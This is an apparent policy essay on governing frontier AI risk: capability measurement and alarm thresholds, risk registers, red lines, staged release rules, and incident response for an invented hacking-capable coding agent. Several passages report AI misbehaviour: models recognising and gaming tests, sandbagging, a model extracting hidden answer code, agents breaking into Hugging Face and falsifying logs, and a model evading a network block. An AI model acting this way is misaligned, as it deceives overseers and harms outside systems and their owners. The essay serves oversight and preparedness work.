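METR anticipated this and was already building longer tasks by the time of its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By February 2026 it described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated", and a set with much longer tasks followed only in November 2026. New tests therefore need their own lead time. If a new one takes a year to build and capability doubles every four months, work on the replacement for a test with a 16-hour ceiling should begin when models reach two hours, a level they had passed by August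 2025.

The new set appeared on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks should make it easier to tell whether models have reached a 20-hour alarm level, but METR has had to estimate how long people would need for them, so the results depend on those estimates.

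#### How wrong a reading can be

Even the shorter tasks leave a wide margin of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for error in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 20 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours.

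Steps of equal size on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A team that measured the doubling time while models were crossing the easy stretch would have expected them to cross the next stretch just as quickly.

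Real work is harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and which a computer can mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to estimate that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. His figure for Google is 9 minutes. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives a figure 33 times as high for OpenAI.

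Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a 20-hour horizon as half a week of an engineer's job. The horizon can still work as a warning sign, as long as the threshold and the test use the same scale. A developer that set its threshold in METR's hours but measured the horizon on its own office work would get the warning far too late.

The 50% success rate also doesn't suit every risk. An attacker who can try ten times may need only a 10% chance at each attempt, which gives about a 65% chance overall if the attempts are independent. Often they aren't independent, and GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third. For a model that runs a city's pumps, even 80% is far too low. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

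A unit can't rely on METR for all its measurements. METR's tracker long had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. Software tasks also don't cover every danger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth but very different horizons in fields such as self-driving, so a threshold for biological weapons needs its own test.

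### When the trend speeds up

The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the institute cut its estimated doubling time for cyberattack capability from eight months to 4.7 within months, and that later models exceeded both trends. In the invented example, a doubling time of eight months would put the alarm at 57 hours, and 4.7 months would put it at 27. If a developer set the alarm using the first figure but capability doubled every 4.7 months, it would have only about seven months between the alarm and the threshold. The safeguard takes eight months to build, so the developer would be late even if it tested on the day a model passed the alarm level.

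A few models above the trend line might reflect a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. By the time anyone can tell which, much of the lead time will be gone, so it is safer to move the alarm earlier right away and move it back if later models return to the old trend.

AI that helps to build AI could shorten the doubling time further. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached its threshold for automated research, which is two years of progress in one. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and reported that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the doubling was a best guess, and that the true figure for October could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

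Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it crosses the threshold. If METR's best guess is right, only about two months passed between an assessment of "not yet" and a pace close to the threshold. That is too little time to set up a safeguard that takes eight months.

People outside Anthropic could hardly have anticipated the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on the company's own capability index had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, but that three unreleased models drove much of the increase in pace. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single step up with no lasting change of pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted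 most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track and publish signs of self-improvement. Without such a law, a regulator has to wait for the developer to warn it.

### False alarms and misses

Lowering the alarm level catches more dangers but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a test flags 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If 2 models in 100 are dangerous, it will flag about 12 in 100, about 10 of them harmless. A higher alarm level might flag only 1% of harmless models but catch only 60% of dangerous ones. It would flag about 2 models in 100, one of them harmless.

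Zhejiang's officials would accept the first test, since they are willing to take ten precautions even if nine prove unnecessary. But if a developer had to halt for eight months at every alarm, its managers would soon start explaining the alarms away. The usual solution is to set two alarm levels. The lower one triggers less disruptive steps, such as more frequent tests and an order for equipment, and the higher one triggers whatever the staged deployment rule requires.

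Measurement errors involve the same trade-off. To guard against a reading that is too low by a factor of 2.3, the developer would lower its alarm threshold from 20 hours to about 9. If the reading was right, the developer would then start almost five months early. Whether the early start is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the first steps are and whether anyone could recover from being late.

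### Models that recognise tests

Warning signs based on tests are reliable only if models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which can make a sign based on behaviour suggest that risk is falling when it is rising.

A model might misbehave in 5% of cases and never recognise a test. Its successor might misbehave in 15% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, but recognise 80% of tests and behave well in all of those. Testers would see misbehaviour fall from 5% to 3% of tests and report an improvement, even though the rate outside tests had tripled.

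Warning signs based on capability are also less reliable if a model has a reason to hide what it can do, because a deliberate failure looks the same as a real one. Models can also raise their scores by cheating. METR began a time-horizon measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly.

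Testers can check a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, for signs that it recognises a test. OpenAI let METR read this working. A model may also notice a test without writing that down, so a lack of such signs is only weak evidence that it didn't notice. Developers can compare test results with logs of real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, and they should be wary if bad behaviour falls as recognition rises. These logs exist only after people have begun using the model, which is one more reason to widen access slowly.

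More time and access also help. In September, METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release. During its 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR had access to training data and internal scores and interviewed staff. This evidence did not depend on how a model behaved in a test that week.

### How forecasts have fared

The doubling time in the formula is a forecast, and good forecasters have recently both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these measurements closely, had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments suggested that the horizon might reach eight hours by that August. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that it had not. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on METR's figures at the time, and the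 doubling time that year was about 135 days. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's best guess for the speedup at Anthropic was a factor of about 2, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Some forecasts look too fast on one measure and too slow on another. Naam estimates that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can now complete by a factor of more than 100. Mowshowitz thinks AI is speeding up research several months ahead of the same scenario. They can both be right, since an AI that fails at long tasks can still save researchers a lot of time on short ones. A unit should check forecasts against the measure it uses for its own alarm.

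After METR's report, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that people should prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving then, because small changes in the rate of acceleration shift the date a great deal. With the date this uncertain, an alarm tied to a measured level works better than a plan tied to a year. Planners need to estimate only how fast models could improve during one lead time, not when they will reach 160 hours.

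For that period it makes sense to use the shortest doubling time that the evidence supports. With a doubling time of 89 days and a further margin of 2.3 for measurement error, the alarm in the example falls to about 4 hours. The best models had reached that level by the end of 2025, so a developer with this threshold and lead time should have started work then.

Errors in the forecast matter less when the lead time is shorter. Suppose a developer assumes a doubling time of four months when the true figure is 89 days. If 12 months pass between the last clean test and a working safeguard, the developer sets its alarm at 20 hours, more than twice the correct 9. If three months pass, it sets the alarm at 95 hours instead of 79.

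## Using the three instruments together

When a test sets off an alarm, a developer has to check its risk register, its red lines and its staged deployment rule. All three may cover the same danger, but each has a different purpose, and people often use one where they need another.

| | Risk register | Red line | Staged deployment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How likely and how bad is this, and who is dealing with it? | What must never happen, whatever the benefit? | What has to work before the next step? |
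| What sets it off | A review date, an incident or a test result | A forbidden act | A test result, or a request to move to the next stage |
| Evidence needed | Estimates, even rough ones | Proof that the act took place | Tests of the model and of its safeguards |
| Who may waive it | The owner may accept a risk, up to a limit set by the board | Nobody | A named committee, which publishes its reasons |
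| What a breach brings | An overdue row goes to the auditor | The system stops and the stated penalty follows | The stage closes until the safeguards work |
| Typical failure | Nobody acts on it | Nobody can detect or punish a breach | Managers loosen it when it gets in the way |

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) show how to connect a register to a staged rule. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. The 1% limit belongs in the register and the 60% threshold in the staged rule. They concede that working out one from the other is still hard.

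Most developers publish only the threshold. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, a capability threshold doesn't specify how likely or how severe a harm the developer would tolerate. The UK nuclear industry does specify this, treating a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

### An invented coding agent

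Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that writes and runs code. Each version is better at finding security flaws than the last, and the staff worry that a future one could break into other organisations' computers. A customer might ask it to, or it might do so unasked because a break-in is the quickest way to finish a job. The figures below are invented.

| Register column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent breaks into an outside system |
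| Reasonable worst case | It gets into a software supplier and spreads harmful code to 2,000 companies, which lose their systems for a week |
| Likelihood | 0.5% to 4% over the next 12 months |
| Harm | $200 million to $900 million |
| Owner | The head of agent engineering, by name |
| Working controls | Filters on customers' requests |
| Gap | Nobody watches the agent's network traffic at night |
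| Trigger | The agent breaks into 5 or more of the 50 test networks |
| Review | 1 March 2027, or at the trigger if that is sooner |

The red line reads: "The agent must not enter any computer system without the permission of the system's owner, whatever the benefit. If it does, the head of security shuts down every copy of that version the same day and informs the owner." The permission condition allows for authorised security testing.

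A ban on break-ins can't guarantee that none will happen, so the register still needs a row for the chance of one. The head of agent engineering may decide that this chance is too small to justify another filter, but may not permit a break-in even if a customer would pay for it.

The staged rule depends on two tests. In the break-in test, testers measure what the agent can do by turning the filters off and telling it to attack 50 simulated company networks. In the conduct test, they give the agent ordinary coding jobs that it could finish faster by breaking into a neighbouring simulated system, and count how often it does so unasked.

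| Stage | Break-in test | Conduct test | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Fewer than 10 of 50 networks | No break-ins in 300 jobs | No live internet access |
| Limited release to 100 known customers | Fewer than 10 | None in 1,000 jobs | The agent can reach only addresses the customer has approved |
| General release | Fewer than 10 | None in 3,000 jobs, run by outside testers | The filters survive 500 hours of attack by an outside red team |

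An agent that breaks into 10 or more networks can't enter or stay in any stage until the developer has added constant monitoring with an automatic cut-off, and an outside auditor has approved it. The register's trigger is lower, at 5 networks, to leave time to build the monitoring.

The conduct test gets longer because each stage exposes more people. With no break-ins in 300 jobs, the true rate is probably below about 1%, and with none in 3,000, below about 0.1%. The test can still miss rare failures, as early drug trials can, so the developer also needs the safeguards in the last column.

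The stages resemble those in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

### A new test result

The developer's staff are using a new version, and its limited release is three weeks away. When the tests were repeated, it broke into 14 of the 50 networks, up from 3 for the last version. It also broke into a neighbouring system, without being asked, in one of 1,000 ordinary jobs. The score has passed the alarm level and the threshold at the same time, so the developer has no lead time and has to stop.

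| Deadline | Who acts | What they do | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | Head of testing | Sends the result to the heads of safety, security and agent engineering | All three |
| 1 day | Head of safety | Stops internal use and cancels the release date | Staged rule |
| 2 days | Head of security | Searches the logs for contact with real outside systems | Red line |
| 5 days | Head of agent engineering | Gets new estimates and raises the likelihood to 3% to 15% | Register |
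| 10 days | Finance director | Decides whether to pay for a night team | Register |
| 30 days | Outside testers | Repeat the conduct test with the new safeguards and report to the auditor | Staged rule |

The status of the stages in the staged rule changes, but the thresholds and the red line do not. The developer owns the simulated networks and allowed the attack on them, so nobody has crossed the red line unless there is evidence in the logs of a break-in somewhere else. Checking the logs matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company, during a test. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on an isolated environment alone to contain a capable model.

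The register changes most. A night team to watch the agent's traffic would cost $2 million a year and halve the loss. At the lowest estimate of harm, $200 million, the team's break-even probability is 2%. The old probability range of 0.5% to 4% included that figure, so the staff could reasonably disagree about the team. The new range is entirely above 2%, so the team is worth its cost even at the lowest estimate of harm.

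One day is a realistic deadline for stopping work. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was already pausing some internal work the day after it concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level. Resuming work takes longer. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of its models got around a network block on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

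#### If the developer publishes the weights

The developer could not enforce these deadlines if people had already downloaded the agent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) combines risk estimates, red lines and release rules for open-weight models in one table with three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a model in the green zone. In the yellow zone it restricts access or widens it in stages, and in the red zone it suspends release.

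They recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for others, and would judge a model by what a well-funded attacker could make it do after retraining it. Testers would therefore have to retrain a copy of the coding agent for hacking before running the break-in test, and the limit might be 5 networks instead of 10.

The framework comes from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, and its example of good practice is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Security partners tested that model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI released the weights last.

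### Using one instrument for another's job

#### A red line with a price

A customer offers the developer $20 million for a version of the agent that is allowed to enter any system. A manager lists the ban on break-ins in the register as a risk, with a 4% likelihood and a harm of $300 million. The expected loss is $12 million, which is less than the payment, so the manager marks the risk "accepted" and signs the contract. If the manager had used the top estimate of $900 million, the expected loss would have been $36 million, and the manager would have turned the contract down.

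This calculation is a sensible way to decide whether to buy another filter, but the ban exists so that nobody does it when a customer is offering money. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces red lines partly to the laws of war, which forbid soldiers to torture prisoners however useful the information might be. An outsider can spot the mistake of applying the calculation to a forbidden act by looking for a score, or the word "accepted" or "exception", beside the act.

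#### A register row with no trigger

A register row can have an owner, a range and a review date and still be out of date for months. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A company that reviewed its register every six months could have missed the whole rise. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High level.

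The sign of this error is a row in the register that has a date but no test result or event that would bring the date forward. Campos and colleagues would have each row list the levels at which particular controls become necessary, so that staff can see when the staged rule will apply.

#### A threshold that rises with the model

After the agent breaks into 14 simulated networks, the developer could raise the limit from 10 to 20 by arguing that real networks are harder to attack. If that is true, it was also true before the test, when nobody had a reason to bring it up.

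A limit set relative to the previous version can also rise without anyone rewriting it. Suppose the rule lets each version break into up to three more networks than the last. A score of 3 could then rise to 18 after five releases, all of which complied with the rule. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up, and they want developers to review the total periodically.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Where companies had published an account of their changes, the account did not clearly identify 64% of them. For example, Google DeepMind once illustrated its threshold for AI that speeds up research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. A later version dropped the figure, but in the announcement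 the company claimed to have "sharpened" its levels. The percentages are approximate because Zhu designed the categories and used language models for much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently.

The signs to look for are a number replaced by an adjective and a revision dated soon after a test result, though neither proves bad faith. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI announced it would rewrite its framework 11 days after its warning about Astra. The timing looks suspicious, but OpenAI was also adding monitoring that requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

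There are also good reasons to raise a threshold. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could change as safeguards improve (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). A developer with better safeguards should be able to show tests of them.

The law gives outsiders some help. California requires large developers that significantly change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice* must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a log of how and why the framework changed. Zhu points out that neither requires a list of every changed commitment, and proposes requiring one. A marked-up copy would meet that requirement, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions.

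### Which to write first

A government that is short of time should start with the red line. It can write a ban on AI agents breaking into computers in a sentence or two, the ban covers every developer at once, and investigators already know how to prove a break-in. Many countries already punish people who do this, so the new law would mainly have to make the developer responsible when nobody told the agent to break in. A staged rule takes longer because the government needs testers, thresholds and the power to stop a release.

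The case for starting with the register is that a government may otherwise ban whichever danger is in the news. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided over red lines for AI that does its own research. One researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another feared that drawing them too early would hold back useful work, and a third thought that the more concrete a line is, the less it relates to the underlying danger. These objections are weak for break-ins, which were illegal long before AI agents existed, but strong for self-improvement, which nobody has defined well. A government should therefore begin with a register and tests for self-improvement.

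A developer should start with the staged rule, because it determines what happens to the next model. Once a test result is known, everyone who wants to release the model has a reason to prefer a threshold just above it. Campos and colleagues want most of this work finished before the final training run, partly to avoid that pressure. The developer could write the red line faster, but putting it in a policy document won't make an agent obey it. The staged rule requires someone to test whether the agent does.

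Campos and colleagues would identify the risks first, then decide how much risk to tolerate, and then set thresholds. A developer that skips the first two steps may test only for dangers that already have a convenient test. Their order is better when release is months away, but a developer with only a week can write a staged rule that allows no outside access until the register is finished, with every hazard listed and an owner named for each.

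## Writing the response plan

A staged deployment rule can keep an agent off the market until its developer is ready, but a response plan is needed to specify whom to call, at any hour, when a released agent misbehaves. Governments have long written such plans for floods and epidemics, and China has begun to include AI in its emergency planning system.

### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. Officials first try to prevent and prepare for emergencies, then watch for signs of one and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally recover and rebuild. The law is part of "One Plan, Three Systems", a system of emergency plans backed by institutions, working procedures and laws that officials have built since the early 2000s. Zhang and colleagues explain that officials have used the four phases for natural disasters,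 severe accidents and public health incidents.

The government added AI to this system in February 2025, when it released a new National Emergency Response Plan. The plan lists "artificial intelligence security" among the fields that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That may be right, but the listing alone doesn't assign anyone a task.

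TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, added detail in its emergency guidelines for generative AI services, dated 15 September 2025 (China Law & Practice, *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards*, 2025). The guidelines follow the four phases and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They sort incidents into ten categories from an existing national standard, including data leaks, cyberattacks, harmful content and tampering with a model. Each incident also gets one of four severity levels. The criteria include the importance of the affected service and its data and the seriousness of business losses (MLex, *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents*, 2025).

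Those criteria mostly measure damage. An agent that has escaped its test environment but hasn't yet caused damage could get a low grade, even though it may be the year's most urgent incident. A developer that uses the four levels should also grade incidents by whether its staff can still stop the system.

The table shows what an AI developer needs in each phase. Most entries adapt measures that Zhang and colleagues suggest.

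| Phase | What the plan needs |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Capability thresholds with a safeguard for each, named people with the power to stop the system, fallbacks for customers, a contact at the regulator |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular capability tests, constant checks for suspicious requests, and an agreement with computing providers to look for unauthorised copies |
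| Response and rescue | Steps for restricting or stopping the model, repairing the flaw, and telling victims, regulators and the public |
| Recovery and reconstruction | An inquiry, conditions for a restart, corrected safety rules and regular exercises |

Zhang and colleagues point out that frontier safety policies fit mainly into the first two phases. A developer that has published only such a policy still needs to write most of the plan for the later phases.

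Customers may resent constant monitoring of what they type. Zhang and colleagues cite Clio, a system Anthropic uses to study how people use its models, as evidence that a company can monitor requests continuously while protecting privacy.

The inquiry in the last phase should be a "blameless postmortem", which looks for failures without punishing the people involved. They usually know most about what went wrong, and they will say less if they expect to lose their jobs. The police in Wuhan took the opposite approach when they reprimanded the doctors.

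### Decisions to fix beforehand

In an emergency, people can lose hours arguing about who is in charge. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public when their feeds are full of false messages. A company needs to settle, on a smaller scale, who declares an emergency and who speaks for it. The following plan is for the developer of the hypothetical coding agent, which is now on general release.

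| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who declares an emergency | The duty manager, as soon as the agent contacts an outside system without permission |
| Who may stop the agent | Any duty engineer, without asking anyone |
| Who may cut its computing power | The head of security or a named deputy, by calling the data centre, which must act within 15 minutes |
| What fails if it stops | Automatic software repairs for 40 customers, including two hospitals, which switch to an older tool |
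| Outside experts | Two security firms under contract, available within four hours |
| Evidence | Logs copied every minute to a store that the agent cannot reach |
| Who speaks to the public | One named director, with a first statement within six hours |
| What permits a restart | A known cause, a tested repair, and the signature of an outside tester |

#### Stopping the system

The engineer on duty should have the power to stop the agent. Suppose that stopping it costs $200,000 an hour in lost work and refunds, while a real attack does $5 million of damage an hour. If the engineer has to wait three hours for a committee, the company saves $600,000 when the alarm is false and loses $15 million when it is real. Stopping the agent is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real attack is above 4%, so the engineer should do it on fairly weak evidence. Most of those stops will turn out to be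 unnecessary, and managers have to treat them as Zhejiang treats an unnecessary evacuation.

The break-even probability depends on who relies on the agent. If the two hospitals had no other tool, stopping it might cost $2 million an hour, and the break-even probability would rise to 40%. An engineer who thought an attack was 20% likely would then have to let the agent run. Giving the hospitals a fallback therefore protects everyone else too, because it lowers the cost of stopping the agent early. Sometimes the developer can also switch off only the part that is causing trouble, as Google did in February 2024 when it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

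A software command to shut down an agent may not be enough if the agent ignores it or has started copies elsewhere. Someone also needs to be able to cut off the agent's computing and network access. Most developers rent at least some of their computing, so they need a contract that obliges the provider to act on a phone call, and a password so that the provider can reject prank calls.

#### Evidence and restart

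The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The developer should therefore keep its copies of the logs where no agent can write to them. Engineers can often freeze a running machine instead of erasing it, which preserves the agent's working memory for investigators. If freezing the machine takes longer than switching it off, they should switch it off, even though the memory will be lost.

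Outside experts need contracts, background checks and access rights before an emergency, because arranging these can easily take a week. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies choose experts from government or independent organisations in advance.

Restarting too early can bring back the original danger. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides the response into containment, which cuts a system off from the computers, networks and power it needs, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. Containment should stay in place until the threat is gone. A company losing $200,000 an hour will be tempted to declare the threat gone as soon as the alarms stop, so the invented plan requires an outside tester to sign off before the restart. The restarted agent should also go back to limited release first.

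### Reporting deadlines

California, New York and the EU require developers to report serious incidents, but the deadlines differ widely. Zhang and colleagues single out four urgent ones: 24 hours in California, 72 hours in New York, and two and five days under the EU's *Code of Practice*. The *Code* and California's SB 53 also set slower deadlines for other incidents.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | What starts the clock |
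|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU *Code* | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer learns that its model was involved |
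| EU *Code* | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU *Code* | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU *Code* | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

The starting point for the RAISE Act deadline is the one described in the governor's announcement of the law. Lawyers should copy the exact wording of each rule into the plan, because one incident can trigger several deadlines at once.

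Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday in January 2027, with the RAISE Act in force, the developer learns that its coding agent has broken into a hospital supplier and that patients are in danger. It has to tell the Californian authorities by 6 p.m. on Saturday and New York by 6 p.m. on Monday. The EU's deadline is Wednesday, or Sunday if the break-in has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The plan should include a half-written report so that somebody can finish it in time for the Saturday deadline.

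All of these reporting deadlines run from when the developer knows of an incident, so a slow investigation delays the report. Staff can guard against this by recording the time of the first alarm and counting from then.

The definitions also leave gaps. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer may not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody, unless the model deceived the developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers can report such cases voluntarily, and the *Code* makes this easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

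### Planning for loss of control

The coding agent's plan assumes that the developer can stop the agent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, covers incidents in which people can no longer restrain a capable AI system. It treats detection, escalation and containment separately.

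Detecting loss of control relies mainly on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with few independent checks. Governments and companies don't agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which signs should worry them most. People can also modify an open model without being monitored. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and a set of criteria, improve their tests, and track large computing resources, since a runaway model would need computers to run on.

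They found that no company or government had set a clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident becomes an emergency. They recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. California's SB 53, signed two months later, mandates reporting and protects these employees, but it doesn't define a threshold for an emergency response.

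*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a starting point. It grades incidents by how severe they are and how long they last, and distinguishes "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. A working plan needs signs that a duty manager can recognise within minutes, such as the ones in this invented scale:

| Level | Sign | Who takes charge | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent exceeded its permissions but stopped when told to | Duty engineer | Keep it off and find the cause |
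| 2 | The agent ignored a stop command or entered an outside system | Head of security | Cut its network and computing, and warn the owners of affected systems |
| 3 | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control | National government | Have computing providers search for the copies and shut them down, and warn other countries |

None of these signs requires an estimate of damage. If someone waits for evidence of damage at level 3, the copies may spread too far to remove.

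Containment is the weakest part of the study, though this is not the researchers' fault. Somani and colleagues ask for "rapid and flexible" measures and for more research on how to contain an AI at all, because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. They also warn that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Zhang and colleagues mention the most practical measure, which is for computing providers to suspend the machines a runaway model is using. That works while the model runs on machines owned by a few large providers that cooperate.

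*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI system deliberately undermines human control. An accident, such as a group of agents doing more than their supervisors can follow, calls for automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset. When a system resists control, someone with authority has to order its containment. The containment has to last until checks show that the danger is over, because a quick reset would give the system another chance to undermine control.

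### What governments have in place

A developer that has written all of this down would still need a government's help at level 3, because no company can order other people's data centres to shut down. In the United States, it is unclear who would give that order. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether federal agencies could detect and respond to urgent AI threats, including loss of control, and recommended planning for plausible threats as well as worst cases. The Future Society, a non-profit that helps officials prepare for AI emergencies, describes the continuing gap as "reporting is not response". It says no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October could take on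 this work if it gets the necessary powers.

The EU has clearer legal authority. Its AI Office receives incident reports under the *Code*, and the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But withdrawing a model from the market is a different task from finding and shutting down copies of it over a weekend.

Britain could fall back on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage and ordinary law is too slow. Ministers didn't use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, relying instead on other laws. An official planning for AI should therefore find out now which ordinary law would allow the government to cut off a data centre, and how many hours the order would take.

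Some international bodies could act without a new treaty. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. The institute also thinks the UN's office for digital technologies could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents. For loss of control over AI, though, the two countries with the most capable developers matter most.

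### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have been discussing an emergency line for AI since 2023. The first formal talks were held in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who recall that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Trump administration let the talks lapse until spring 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, alarmed both governments.

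Progress has been quick since then, at least on paper. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By 26 September, both governments had confirmed a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI", a term Trump dislikes.

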